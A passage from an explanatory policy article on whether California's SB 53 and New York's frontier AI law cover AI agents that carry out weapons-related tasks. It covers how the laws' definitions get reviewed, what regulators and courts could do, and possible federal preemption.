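
A court could settle the meaning sooner, but only if a case depended on it. A developer that leaves agents out of its framework may never come to either state attorney general's attention. The first case is more likely to involve a misleading statement or a developer's failure to file a report after an attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is formally co-sponsoring both new bills, according to Mowshowitz. A developer might cite that support as a sign that SB 53 is too narrow, but this would be a poor argument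 about weapons unless the bills changed the weapons wording.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend any updates. The required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", and the department cannot change any of the definitions itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer directly, but the legislature replaced that power with the department's yearly report, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

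Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability". This criticism is especially fair for the weapons wording. Legislators expected the size of models and companies to change, so they provided for a review of the definitions that depend on size. They did not do the same for "assistance", although models have since moved from answering questions towards carrying out tasks.

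The department could still raise the problem in its report, and legislators would be free to act on it. The Office of Emergency Services could also publish guidance, or a reporting form, with an example of an agent that carries out a weapons task. A court would not have to follow the example, but a developer that ignored it would have trouble claiming that it had no warning.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has more power because it can make rules. It could adopt a rule stating that "assistance" includes completing a stage of the work. This rule would interpret a word the legislature left open, so it would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A rule that added weapons manufacture to the listed crimes probably would not, since the legislature chose those crimes itself.

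The office could also leave the definition as it is and rely on the requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail". It could use a rule to ask each large developer to explain how it tests AI agents, as well as AI advisers, for weapons risks. Large developers would probably give California the same answer, because the two states require almost the same framework.

The office does not appear to have proposed a rule on the definition yet. From 2028, it may also recommend changes to the law, including to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

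Federal action could make the question moot. Moses reports that the US Justice Department's AI litigation task force targets California's laws, among others. Moses expects the task force to resist any binding safety requirement, which would make AB 1 a more obvious target than SB 53. A federal statute overriding the state acts looks less likely in the near term because, according to White, Congress seems unable to compromise on AI rules.
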